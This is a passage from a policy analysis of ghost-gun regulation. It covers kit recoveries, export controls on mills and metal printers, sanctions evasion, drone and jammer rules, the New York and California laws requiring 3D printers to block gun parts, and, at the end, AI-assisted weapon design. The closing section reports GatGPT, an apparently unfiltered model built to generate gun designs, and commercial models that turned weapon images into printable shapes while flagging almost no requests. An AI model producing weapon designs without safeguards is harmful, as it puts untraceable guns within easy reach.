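Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had no statewide ban on kits in 2023, yet police recoveries of guns without serial numbers fell in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Boston, so state bans cannot be the whole explanation. The federal rule is a plausible cause, but gun violence was also falling across the country, and these counts do not include guns with serial numbers for comparison. The smaller cities' percentages are based on only a few dozen guns. Cities that wanted the Supreme Court to uphold the rule also had little reason to report increases.

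Chicago police still recovered about 400 ghost guns a year through 2025, even though Illinois had banned them in 2022 and the federal rule also applied. One possible reason is that the police were finding different items. The Tribune describes a parole check on a 20-year-old in which officers found four printed receivers. The official category can also include conversion devices, so the number of kit guns could have fallen while the total stayed steady.

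In the cities that Everytown for Gun Safety studied, recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell 43 per cent from 2022 to 2024. This is the most direct evidence about kits because it tracks one company's products. Recoveries of all guns also fell over the study period, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. San Diego County reported a 39 per cent fall in ghost guns in 2024, which officials there credited to their ban and their lawsuits (Times of San Diego, 2025). But California also recorded its lowest rate of gun homicide that year (California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, 2026).

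Printed guns have replaced some of the missing kits, though probably few so far. California police recovered roughly 2,500 fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021. The 20 cities that had tracked printed guns for five years found only 325 of them in 2024. These figures cover different places and years, and officers may miss some printed frames, but the gap is large.

Kits sold before 2022 will keep turning up for years. Court documents show that one company sold more than 200,000 of them into California in about six years. One would therefore expect recoveries to decline slowly even if new sales had stopped overnight.

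Gun-rights writers object that this effort addresses a small part of the problem. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, reports that privately made guns were 3.2 per cent of the guns ATF traced from 2017 to 2023, and 1.5 per cent of those linked to homicides. The national share is small, but it had reached 5.4 per cent by 2023 and was much higher in some places. In California, ghost guns made up 18 per cent of the guns recovered from homicides in 2021.

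The two sides also disagree about who bought the kits. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center argues that hobbyists would have kept buying after the rule, since they only had to pass a background check, so the collapse in sales shows that many customers were avoiding one. The collapse is some evidence for this, but companies also closed or stopped offering kits, and some lawful owners dislike any record of their guns. California's figures also give his argument some support. From 2018 the state let people with home-made guns apply for a serial number after a background check. By the end of 2023 it had received applications for 7,784 guns, while police had recovered 37,064 without serial numbers.

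The Texas injunction could produce better evidence than any of these figures. If Defense Distributed sells its four products without checks, only buyers in states with their own bans will still face restrictions. If recoveries of those products then rise mainly in states without bans, that would be good evidence that the federal rule had been keeping recoveries down.

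## Controls on machine tools, drones and radio jammers, 2022 to 2026

Milling machines, drones and radio jammers have no part equivalent to a gun's frame or receiver for governments to regulate. Export controls instead depend on what a machine can do, aviation rules on who is flying a drone and where, and radio rules on whether a device disrupts other people's signals. Only some of these rules apply to a person working at home, and several were not written for that purpose.

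### How export lists pick out a machine

Governments restrict exports of the best machine tools because arms manufacturers use them to make parts for engines, missiles and nuclear equipment. Officials can't name every model, so they set technical thresholds and require an export licence for any machine that meets them. The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) has two main entries for machines that cut or grind metal.

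One entry depends mostly on how closely a machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction. A mill that moves along three straight axes and turns about a fourth needs a licence if it can return to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. The other, broader entry covers mills that position the cutter to within six thousandths of a millimetre, less than a tenth of the width of a typical human hair.

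The broader entry also covers mills based on their number of axes. A basic mill moves along three axes, left and right, back and forth, and up and down. Better ones can also tilt or turn the cutter or the workpiece while cutting, so they can follow a complicated curve, such as a turbine blade, without anyone repositioning the metal. The EU list includes any mill that can coordinate five axes at once, regardless of its precision, except for some very large machines.

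The wording closes some gaps. A mill counts if it can be fitted with computer control according to its manufacturer's specification, even if the exporter ships it without the electronics. A machine that both mills and turns has to be checked against the criteria for each. Both entries exclude machines that can make only gears, camshafts or a few other products, because a factory could not easily use them for anything else.

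Most desktop mills fall below these thresholds. They typically have three axes and are much less precise than the listed machines, but they can make many metal parts, including gun frames. Small five-axis mills are the exception and need a licence for export from the EU because of their number of axes alone. The EU amended the list again in November 2026, changing some technical limits, according to *Check your material master* by the software company AEB.

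The US list also has a lower tier for less capable equipment. *Classification Details*, a copy of the American entries, shows that the government controls some simpler computer-controlled machine tools only for anti-terrorism reasons. Goods that the Commerce Department regulates but does not list fall into a residual class called EAR99, according to the eCFR. Exporters can send EAR99 goods to most places without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or blacklisted buyers.

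Lowering the thresholds would do little to stop home gunmakers, because someone who buys a mill in their own country needs no export licence, however precise the machine is. It would also subject many schools and small workshops abroad to licensing.

### The 2024 rule on metal printers

In September 2024 the US began to require export licences for some industrial 3D printers that build metal parts, usually by melting powder or wire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) explains that manufacturers already use metal printers for parts of military aircraft and missiles. The bureau was mainly concerned about the next generation of printers, which it expected to make possible military equipment that standard printers could not realistically produce.

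The rule lists a process instead of setting a limit on precision. A metal printer needs a licence only if it has all four of these features, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restated when it corrected a wrong cross-reference that December:

- It melts or fuses the metal with a laser, an electron beam or an electric arc.
- It works in a vacuum or an inert gas, which keeps air away from the hot metal.
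- It has a camera or another sensor that follows the heat source and watches the metal during the build.
- It uses those readings to adjust itself while it is still printing.

The entry therefore does not cover a metal printer that lacks the last feature, even if it has the other three and can make strong parts. It also does not cover any printer designed only for plastic. The list separates advanced industrial printers from ordinary ones quite well, but making a gun does not require an advanced one.

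For printers that meet all four tests, the licence requirement applies to every destination except countries that have adopted equivalent controls. This exemption gives other governments a reason to adopt them too. The Bureau expects to approve exports to a group of mostly allied countries and to refuse them for countries of concern, including China and Russia. It judges the rest case by case. The EU added metal printing systems and some related powders to its own list in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

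The US rule also covers software and technical knowledge for developing or producing these printers. A company may need a licence to share them with an employee in the United States who is a citizen of a country of concern, although people who already had access could keep it. These controls do not depend on which objects somebody prints, unlike the Commerce Department's rule on gun files.

### How machines reached Russian arms factories

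Export controls depend heavily on what buyers tell sellers. An exporter usually asks for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the machine and for what. That statement can be false, as it was in an Austrian case.

A company in Vienna forged these certificates to supply computer-controlled machines and metalworking tools to the Russian arms industry in breach of EU sanctions, according to Reuters' *Austria breaks up sanctions-evasion scheme supplying Russian arms industry* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris' *Austria* (2026) reports that the real customer was Rostec, Russia's state-owned arms group, and that factories used the goods to make engines for missiles and fighter jets. The network used companies in eight other places, including Hong Kong, Turkey, and the EU members Poland and Lithuania.

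The Kyiv Independent's *Austria uncovers international network circumventing EU sanctions* quotes Austria's interior ministry as saying that the certificates had misled European manufacturers "into believing the goods would remain in third countries". On this account, the manufacturers had asked where the machines would go and received forged certificates. They could have learned the truth only by checking where the machines went after delivery.

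The purchases for Russian military users went back to 2019, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forged end-user certificates through eight countries*. Police searched four properties in August 2025 and found evidence of exports worth €3.3 million (nearly $3.9 million), most of them through Hong Kong and Turkey. They arrested the company's 28-year-old director in May 2026, after finding signs that he planned to keep exporting. They also seized machines and tools worth nearly $164,000, about 4 per cent of the value already delivered. By 24 August 2026 a court had convicted two people, Duane Morris reported.

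Duane Morris' *Germany and Bulgaria* (2025) describes a German case in which investigators raided a machine-tool manufacturer suspected of sending 20 machines worth more than €5.5 million to Russia, and reports charges against three people. If the allegations are true, better certificates would not have stopped the shipments, because the company would have known where its machines were going.

Manufacturers have some power over a machine even after they sell it, because the owner may still need spare parts or authorization codes from them. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), found that the Californian manufacturer Haas Automation had indirectly supplied sanctioned Russian entities with one computer-controlled machine, 13 orders of spare parts and seven machine authorization codes between December 2019 and March 2022. Haas agreed to pay $1,044,781.

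The Commerce Department brought its own 41 charges over spare parts. Haas had sold the parts to its distributors, who used them to service machines belonging to blacklisted organisations in China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security valued the parts at about $29,254 but noted that the machines were worth far more. The Bureau put Haas's combined penalties at about $2.5 million. Nearly $1.5 million of that was for the parts, which gives manufacturers good reason to watch their distributors.

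Restricting spare parts and codes is useful for controlling large industrial machines, because owners return to the manufacturer for years. It is much less useful for cheap desktop machines, which hobbyists often repair with generic parts. The Austrian network also needed a company, forged paperwork and partners abroad, all of which left evidence for investigators, while someone who orders a small mill for a garage leaves only an ordinary receipt.

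### Home-built drones have to identify themselves

A hobbyist can build a drone from a 3D-printed body and bought motors, batteries and electronics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, treats only the finished aircraft as the drone, not any of these parts. Its rules apply mainly once somebody flies the drone outdoors.

People who fly for recreation must register with the FAA if their drone weighs more than 250 grams, and those who fly for work must register a drone of any weight. They must also mark the registration number on the outside of the drone. These rules apply to both factory-built and home-built drones. US law is therefore stricter about marking a home-built drone than a home-built gun, which usually needs no number. But a drone can be traced to its owner through this number only if the owner registered.

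Since September 2023, drones that need registration have also had to comply with the Remote ID rule, though the FAA held off full enforcement until March 2024. The drone broadcasts an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the location of either the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcast. The FAA can match the number to a registered owner, but the public cannot.

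Manufacturers must build a Remote ID broadcast into most new drones. The FAA exempts aircraft that a person builds solely for education or recreation from the manufacturing requirements, but the pilot must still fit a separate broadcast module or fly at an FAA-approved site for drones without one. This division suits home production well because a hobbyist avoids a factory's approval process, while other people can still find out whose drone is overhead.

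A separate 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without FAA authorisation. It also applies however the drone was made. A camera bracket stays legal until somebody uses it to carry such a weapon, so hobbyists don't have to prove in advance what each part is for.

Evidence on compliance is weak. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, but that total doesn't show what share of owners comply, because it leaves out those who ignore the rule. Remote ID broadcasts help only if someone nearby receives them and knows how to respond, and the Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that the police agencies it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it.

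The FBI received more than 5,000 tips about reported drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024, about 100 of which produced leads worth pursuing. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft, helicopters and stars. Remote ID could have helped identify the lawful drones, but the absence of a signal does not show whether an object is a star or a drone with its broadcast off.

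Someone planning an attack would have little reason to comply with Remote ID, so it is more useful against careless pilots. It may also help police notice such people, since a drone that is visible but not broadcasting deserves a closer look. This works better around an airport with good detection equipment than over an ordinary suburb.

### Restrictions on foreign drones and parts

The other major US drone policy restricts drones based on where they are made. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of listed equipment cannot get the FCC approval needed for import and sale in the United States.

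Officials worried about foreign control of drones and the data they collect, and about American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Congress had already ordered a security review of two Chinese manufacturers, DJI and Autel, and required the FCC to add their products to its list if no agency completed the review within a year. No agency did, and the FCC went further and listed drones made in any foreign country. In January 2026 it temporarily exempted some that the Defense Department had approved or that contained enough American parts.

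Under the decision, people could keep flying drones they already owned, and shops could keep selling models that the FCC had approved earlier. It affects hobbyists mainly through the supply of parts. The critical components include motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone stable. Many of these come from China, so builders may gradually face higher prices and less choice, but they can still use older models and parts they already have.

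The FCC's general rules also let a person build up to five radio devices for personal use without approval, provided that they do not sell them or build them from a kit. The devices still must not cause harmful interference. Someone who designs and builds the electronics for a single drone may therefore need no approval, though a company would need it to sell a thousand copies of the same electronics.

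The FCC's restriction is a strong way to push foreign companies out of the US market but a poor way to stop one person from building a dangerous drone. It does not distinguish harmful designs from harmless ones, and it does not restrict American parts. If finished drones become scarce, it could lead more people to build their own. The FCC did not adopt it as a weapons control, however, so it would be unfair to judge it mainly as one.

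### The ban on radio jammers

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other signals, such as phone calls, satellite navigation or the link between a drone and its pilot. US law on jammers is much simpler than the law on guns or drones. The Communications Act of 1934 bans making, importing, selling, shipping or using radio devices that break the FCC's rules, and separately bans deliberate interference with authorised radio communications. The FCC will not approve a device whose purpose is to interfere, so ordinary buyers cannot legally buy a jammer.

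The ban covers both factory-made and home-made jammers. The allowance for five home-made devices does not exempt jammers, because the maker must still avoid harmful interference. The law has exceptions for the federal government and for exports, but none for a shopkeeper who wants quiet or a driver who wants privacy. It does not expressly forbid possessing a jammer, whereas the New South Wales law on gun files does forbid possessing the files.

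Regulators have penalized both large sellers and individual users of jammers, though the clearest cases are from before 2022. In 2016 the FCC fined C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese online retailer, $34.9 million for marketing 285 models of jammer to Americans. Undercover investigators had bought ten of them. Such a large fine serves as a warning to other sellers, but the US government may struggle to collect it from a company with no property in the country, and other websites can sell the same jammers.

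In 2013, a mobile phone company complained that its masts along a highway were getting interference during the morning and evening rush hours. Over several days, FCC agents tracked the signal to the car of a Florida commuter, Jason Humphreys, who had been using a jammer to keep other drivers off their phones. When sheriff's deputies stopped him, their own radios lost contact with their dispatcher. The FCC fined him $48,000.

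In another case, a New Jersey truck driver, Gary Bojczak, used a satellite-navigation jammer to hide his movements from his employer. It disrupted a landing-guidance system at Newark airport, and in 2013 the FCC proposed to fine him $31,875. Officials found both men because a jammer has to transmit to work, and its signal can be traced.

The signal a jammer emits makes it easier to police than a printed gun, which gives off nothing until someone fires it. But officials still need a reason to look for the signal. Phone companies and airports monitor their own systems and have staff who will complain about interference, while a family whose phones stop working for ten minutes will probably blame the network. Someone who jams briefly and moves on may never be caught, so a list of fines understates how many people use jammers.

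### Which rules apply to a home maker

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on one person building at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export thresholds for machine tools and metal printers | When someone exports a listed machine or shares controlled technology | Almost none if the person buys an ordinary machine locally |
| FCC restrictions on foreign drones | When a company seeks approval for a new model | Fewer new parts to choose from |
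| Drone registration and Remote ID | When someone flies a drone that needs registration | A duty to register and broadcast, with no exception for home-built drones that fly outside approved sites |
| Jammer ban | When someone makes, imports, sells, ships or uses a jammer | A complete ban on making or using one |

Governments designed the export lists to slow down states and arms companies, and the lists should be judged on that. The Austrian network got machines worth millions past them, but it had to forge paperwork for years, and rerouting goods through third countries usually adds cost and delay. These obstacles hinder a factory that needs dozens of precise machines and a steady supply of parts, but not someone who needs one imprecise machine.

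Limits on sale work best where a few companies supply most of the market, which is why Polymer80 was vulnerable to them and large drone manufacturers are too. The limits have less effect once buyers can replace the regulated product with general-purpose parts. Drone builders can almost do this already, because the motors and batteries they need are also used in many harmless products.

Of these controls, only rules on use clearly apply to a single maker who neither exports nor sells anything. They also burden lawful hobbyists less than a ban on tools would. Their weakness is that officials usually act after the drone has taken off or the jammer has started transmitting. That delay may be tolerable when a pilot strays too close to an airport, but it is much less tolerable with an armed drone, because its first flight may be the attack.

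This approach works poorly for guns. Americans may lawfully own and carry them in many places, and a printed gun need not emit any signal that police could routinely detect, as they can a drone's Remote ID broadcast or a jammer's interference. Lawmakers who want to stop a printed gun before anyone uses it have to control the parts, the design file or the machine that makes it.

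## Laws that require 3D printers to refuse gun parts, 2025 to 2026

In 2026, New York and California each passed a law that would ban the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology, meaning software in or around a printer that checks a print job and refuses it if it appears to be a gun part. Neither ban has taken effect, and both depend on experts first concluding that the technology is feasible. Many people who work in 3D printing think it is not.

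Officials first asked companies to act voluntarily, and legislators then tried to compel them. In March 2025 Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, wrote to Creality, a Chinese printer manufacturer. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked it to use AI tools to stop its printers from making guns, and to remove weapon designs from its file-sharing site. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* describes a Washington State bill to ban sales of printers without blocking software. That bill came before New York's proposal, but New York was the first state to enact such a law.

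### New York's law

New York put the requirement in its state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026. In March, Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* had described the draft as covering every printer operating in the state. The enacted ban covers only sales and deliveries, so people can keep using the printers they own.

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a printer very broadly, as any machine that can use a digital design file to build an object by adding material or reshape one by removing it. Computer-controlled mills therefore count as printers, whatever their size or price. California's 2022 law on mills covers only those made mainly for gunmaking. Mills are also harder to check than printers. A mill's instructions describe only the material it cuts away, so software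 may not be able to identify the finished object without information about the starting material.

The technology must block every print job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, any "major component" of a gun, and conversion devices. Because the printer must refuse by default, it should not print a file the software cannot read.

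Officials have to take several steps before the ban begins:

- Within 90 days of the law taking effect, the state's criminal justice division, its department of state and the State University of New York must convene a working group of experts in printing, AI, gun regulation and product safety.
- Within a year of convening, the group must recommend minimum standards for blocking technology, including safeguards against circumvention.
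- Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the division must issue rules.
- One year after that, the sales ban starts.

ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reported that the law would take effect in mid-June 2026. If each body involved took all the time it was allowed, the ban would begin in about June 2029.

The working group can also stop the process by finding and reporting that requiring blocking technology is not technologically feasible. The division then need not write any rules until the group changes its mind, and without rules the ban does not start. The law does not define "feasible", and the answer depends on how many mistakes the group is willing to accept. Software can clearly recognise the best-known gun files, but it may not be able to recognise most gun parts while rarely refusing anything else.

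The division may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns police have seized. It must share the library with printer manufacturers, experienced software companies and experts who are developing detection software, and must set safeguards against leaks and misuse. Scans could help detect designs that nobody has posted publicly. But the library would be an unusually well-organised collection of working gun designs, and its value depends on many companies having access to it. Some of those companies are foreign, and sending them files for gun frames may require a federal export licence.

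The ban is in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). It exempts only buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence and who get written permission from the attorney general. Schools, hospitals and factories are not exempt, so only people licensed to work on guns could buy an unrestricted printer. The ban applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer, which seems to include a hobbyist selling an old one.

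Only members of the gun industry face a fixed penalty of $5,000 per product. The attorney general can seek a court order and restitution against other sellers, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue them. Neither section punishes an owner for removing the software.

### California's AB 2047

The June 2026 draft of California's law would have required the state's Department of Justice to publish performance standards by September 2028, and would have banned printers without blocking technology from December 2029. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) questioned whether the department had the technical capacity to do this. In August, legislators made the blocking requirement depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for materials and products. The Assembly approved the final version by 60 votes to 18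 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and nine other gun bills on 26 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), requires the department to check every quarter, starting no later than 1 July 2027, whether ASTM has published standards for blocking technology. If ASTM's standards "demonstrate that it is technologically feasible" to equip printers with the technology, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum performance standards. The sales ban starts one year later. The department may depart from ASTM's standards and borrow from those of another state, such as New York.

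If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check. The law remains in place but would probably have no effect.

Kerry Stevenson, who runs the trade site Fabbaloo, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never issue a standard and the law is "effectively neutered". In June, however, the committee's staff had heard that ASTM would publish relevant standards a few months before September 2028. That would be well before the cut-off, and the ban could then begin in 2031. But a standard might only describe how to test a detector, without showing that any detector passes. The department would then have to decide whether the standard demonstrates feasibility.

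The August amendments also removed most of the means of enforcement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a June draft with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, private lawsuits, a public list of approved printers, and a new crime of disabling the software in order to make guns. The enacted law has none of these. It makes selling a non-compliant printer unlawful but sets no penalty, so state lawyers would need to rely on more general laws, perhaps the unfair competition law they are using against Gatalog.

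The final law also dropped the draft's exemptions for printers sold only to aerospace, car, biomedical and engineering companies, and for private sales of printers bought before the state published its list. It exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the department can add other exemptions. The text doesn't limit the law to future sales of consumer printers, although Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the law, describes those sales as its focus in *LEADING THE WAY* (2026).

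| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled mills | 3D printers |
| What the software must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, conversion devices | Guns and conversion devices |
| Who decides whether it is feasible | A state working group | The Department of Justice, based on ASTM's standards |
| Likely start of the ban | About June 2029, if the group finds it feasible and officials use all their time | As late as 2031, if ASTM publishes in 2028 |
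| If the technology is not feasible | No rules until the group changes its mind | No duty to keep checking after 1 July 2029 |
| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths with written permission | Printers used only for props, and any the department adds |
| Penalty in the law itself | $5,000 per product for the gun industry; court orders and damages for others | None |

### Three ways to recognise a gun part

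The simplest method is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the fingerprints of known files in a library. This is fast and almost never flags the wrong object, but an exact fingerprint changes whenever the file does, even if the printed object would be the same. *SAMS* (2026), a paper on protecting printing files from sabotage, describes AB 2047 as requiring a check that a model does not match a known threat. The June draft also required detectors to find modified versions of known files, so exact matching would not have been enough. The enacted law does not specify a method.

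A second method compares shapes. The software measures features of a model, such as its dimensions and the arrangement of its surfaces, and looks for similar designs in the library. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph (Lieb 2026, Associated Press). Someone has to set the threshold for a match, and a looser threshold flags more altered gun designs but also more innocent objects.

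The third method is machine learning. Developers train a model on many shapes labelled as gun parts or as something else, and the model then estimates which group a new shape belongs to. It can recognise a design that is not in any library if the design resembles those in the training data, which could matter for shapes drawn from scratch or generated with AI.

*C3PO* (2018), an early research project, proposed two versions of this idea. In one, a module converts a copy of the printer's instructions into images and checks them for a weapon before printing starts. In the other, three cameras inside the printer watch the object take shape, and the module stops the job if it identifies a weapon with enough confidence. The cameras work regardless of which program prepared the job. However, the printer may have made much of the part before the module identifies it, and every printer would need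 the extra hardware.

Where the check runs matters as much as the method. California's June draft described two main options. The first puts the detector in the printer's firmware, its built-in control software, which receives only the list of movements. The second puts it in the slicing program, which already has the object's shape. The printer must then accept jobs only from that program, because otherwise the owner could use another. The second option makes detection easier but shuts out the independent slicing programs that many hobbyists use.

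### Parts whose shape does not reveal their use

All three methods examine the object, while the law is concerned with how someone will use it. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) raises the question of how software could tell a replica from a weapon, or a gun barrel from a tube. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a wall hanger that looks like a conversion device. Conversely, Timothy Watson sold hundreds of conversion devices disguised as household items.

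Some parts are harder to detect than others. A printed pistol frame has to hold factory-made components, so its designer cannot freely change the places where they fit. A detector can look for those distinctive places. A conversion device is harder to tell apart from harmless objects because many of them are also small and simple. Police in several places find more conversion devices than printed guns. A joint police and ATF investigation in Modesto, California, recovered 105 conversion devices and one printed gun in July 2026. Software that worked well on frames could therefore still miss the most common items.

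A detector could ask the user about the job or check what else the user has printed. A dishonest user would lie, and keeping a history would mean storing records of lawful work. New York's and California's definitions call only for evaluating the file.

### What existing products can do

Companies have offered detection software for years. Fox News covered an early version from Create It REAL, whose chief executive said that users could still print other models. Fox News also pointed out that anyone who wanted a gun could use a printer without the software. *Daring AM* describes two newer efforts. 3DPrinterOS, which manages printers over the internet, is developing an algorithm with Montclair State University in New Jersey, and Print&Go sells 3D GUN'T, which Bragg mentioned in his letter to Creality.

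Nobody seems to have published independently measured error rates for these products. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety could not find any performance standards for such software, so if a company announced an accuracy figure, there would be no agreed set of gun files and harmless objects to test it against.

Lieb reported that Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-comparison software, considers the technology mature, already in use and ready for gun parts. But an engineer searching for similar parts can ignore a few bad results, while a printer that blocks jobs automatically acts on every bad result. Thingiverse uses AI only to flag suspicious uploads and leaves the decision to a person. Human review suits a site that publishes files better than a home printer, whose owner expects the job to start at once.

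Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggests that catching 90 per cent of gun parts would probably be good, but warns about false positives, which are harmless jobs that the software flags. To see why these matter, suppose that people send 1,000,000 jobs to their printers, 100 of them for gun parts, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the gun parts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else.

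| Hypothetical jobs | Blocked | Printed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gun parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful objects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All jobs | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Under 1 per cent of the detector's alerts are correct, even though it catches nearly every gun part. Catching every one would hardly change this, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one lawful job in 10,500. Even if gun parts were 100 times as common as in the example, about half the alerts would still be wrong.

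Such a detector might still be worth using, because it stops 95 gun jobs and refusing to print a toy does much less harm than printing a gun. But an alert would be a poor reason for police to search somebody's home. Reviewing all 10,094 alerts at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, and the reviewer would see a great many private designs. Neither law requires manufacturers to offer users an appeal, although regulators could add one.

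People who print props, toy guns or pipe fittings could also see false alarms often, while people who print vases might never see one. California's exemption for props helps studios with dedicated printers but not a hobbyist who makes film costumes and shelf brackets on the same printer.

A catch rate measured in a laboratory would also tend to overstate how well the software works later, because gun designers would look for ways to evade it. To address this, the June draft required regular updates and a minimum standard for resisting evasion. It also barred regulators from demanding perfect detection. The enacted law leaves all of this to ASTM and the department.

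### The case for the laws

California already forbids anyone without a state manufacturer's licence to print a gun, but police usually discover the offence after the gun exists. Supporters of blocking laws want to prevent the printing itself, especially by teenagers. Everytown for Gun Safety cites an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom, and police in Santa Rosa arrested a 14-year-old who was making a gun with a printer. Blocking software is most likely to stop a teenager who owns one ready-made printer and downloads a popular file.

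Some of the supporters' other examples are weaker. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited the seizure of three printers and 167 guns in Santa Rosa. About 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests that they were made in factories. A printer that refused to make gun parts would have done little about most of them.

A common standard could also help manufacturers that want to block gun parts. A company that does so now pays for the software, annoys some customers and may lose them to a competitor. A sales ban would put every seller in the state in the same position, and a published test would let buyers and regulators compare products. Bragg told ABC7 New York that the law "could be a complete game changer". *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* argues that New York and California are large enough to make manufacturers change the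 printers they sell everywhere. That would spread the cost over more machines, but it would also cause false alarms in states where printing a gun is legal. Manufacturers could avoid this by turning the software on only in certain states, but that would make it easier to get around.

### Objections and replies

The laws do not affect the millions of printers that people already own. This gap weakens the laws at first but matters less each year as old machines break and new hobbyists buy their first printer. Limits on reselling old printers would shrink the gap faster, but they would also burden lawful owners who want to sell a working machine.

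Open-source printers are a more lasting problem because hobbyists can build them from common components and run them with software that anyone may inspect and change. Opponents of AB 2047, including the EFF, told the Senate committee that altering a design or avoiding the blocking software would take little skill, and that people would share their methods. Supporters can reply that most teenagers will not build a printer to make one gun. That reply is strong for changes that each maker has to carry out alone, but much weaker for altered files, which one skilled designer can make and everyone else can download.

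Blocking software could also burden open-source developers who have nothing to do with guns. *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, an EFF post about an earlier draft, objected that the bill would allow open-source programs only if they contained approved blocking software. The June draft had directed regulators to consider designs compatible with open-source systems if they were as hard to defeat as other designs, which is difficult to achieve when users can rewrite the program.

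On privacy, the opponents argued that printers lack the computing power to run the checks, so manufacturers would have to send every job to their own servers, which could include medical devices or a company's secret prototypes. Several small aerospace companies joined the opposition. Slicing programs, however, often run on the owner's computer, which is far more powerful than the printer. The check could run there and download updates, as antivirus programs do, though it is unknown whether this would be accurate enough. Neither law requires manufacturers to keep the check local or limits what they may store, and regulators could reduce the privacy risk considerably by adding such rules.

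Nobody has a reliable estimate of what these laws will cost. The California Rifle & Pistol Association expects testing and certification to raise prices and hurt small businesses. Adafruit, an American electronics company, warned that New York's draft would make life harder for schools, libraries and hospitals. Removing California's industrial exemption may make the cost more visible, because large manufacturers that had stayed out of the debate now have a reason to join it. Everytown replies that manufacturers will have time to adapt before the ban begins. That time helps them plan, but they will also have to keep updating the software for as long as people use the printers.

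Weinberg (2026) accepts that governments may regulate guns but concludes that compulsory screening is not an effective way to do it. He worked on this problem when he oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service. His experience carries some weight because a printing service can see its customers' files and ask customers questions. If such a company has trouble identifying gun parts, software in a home printer is likely to be less reliable.

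Courts may also find these laws unconstitutional. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the Second Amendment posed little problem for AB 2047, because the bill regulates the commercial sale of machines and not guns themselves. But two months later Judge O'Connor rejected ATF's rule on gun kits, which also regulates sellers. His ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, but opponents can cite it. The staff were less sure about free speech, because the state would require companies to put particular code in their products, and they called a compulsory limit on such general-purpose machines "a new step". Courts may not settle either question until one of the states has written its rules, because no seller has to change a printer before then.

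## AI help with designing weapons, 2023 to 2026

Software that looks for gun parts works best on designs already in a library, but an AI model can draw a new shape for each person who asks. In October 2026 Cody Wilson of Defense Distributed test-fired a plastic pistol that his group's model, GatGPT, had helped design. The pistol was crude, but five months earlier researchers had found that commercial models intended for artists and hobbyists would turn pictures of weapons into printable shapes, and that the companies running them flagged almost none of the requests.

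### From a chatbot to the WASP

GatGPT began in September 2023 as a chatbot. The OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a system trained on firearms data and built without standard safety filters. The entry lists possible future harm but no actual incident. At that stage GatGPT mainly answered questions about guns, and people could already find those answers in books, videos and forums.

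Three years later GatGPT was also producing designs. Defense Distributed had trained it on the gun files in DEFCAD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*. Landymore (2026), in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds*, says DEFCAD holds millions of digital guns and gun parts, and that GatGPT can also pick parts for a build. Wilson told The Verge, a technology news site, that his real achievement was "an AI that can generate guns". He demonstrated it with a pistol called the WASP, which he says he made by talking to GatGPT in ordinary language. He says anyone else could do the same.

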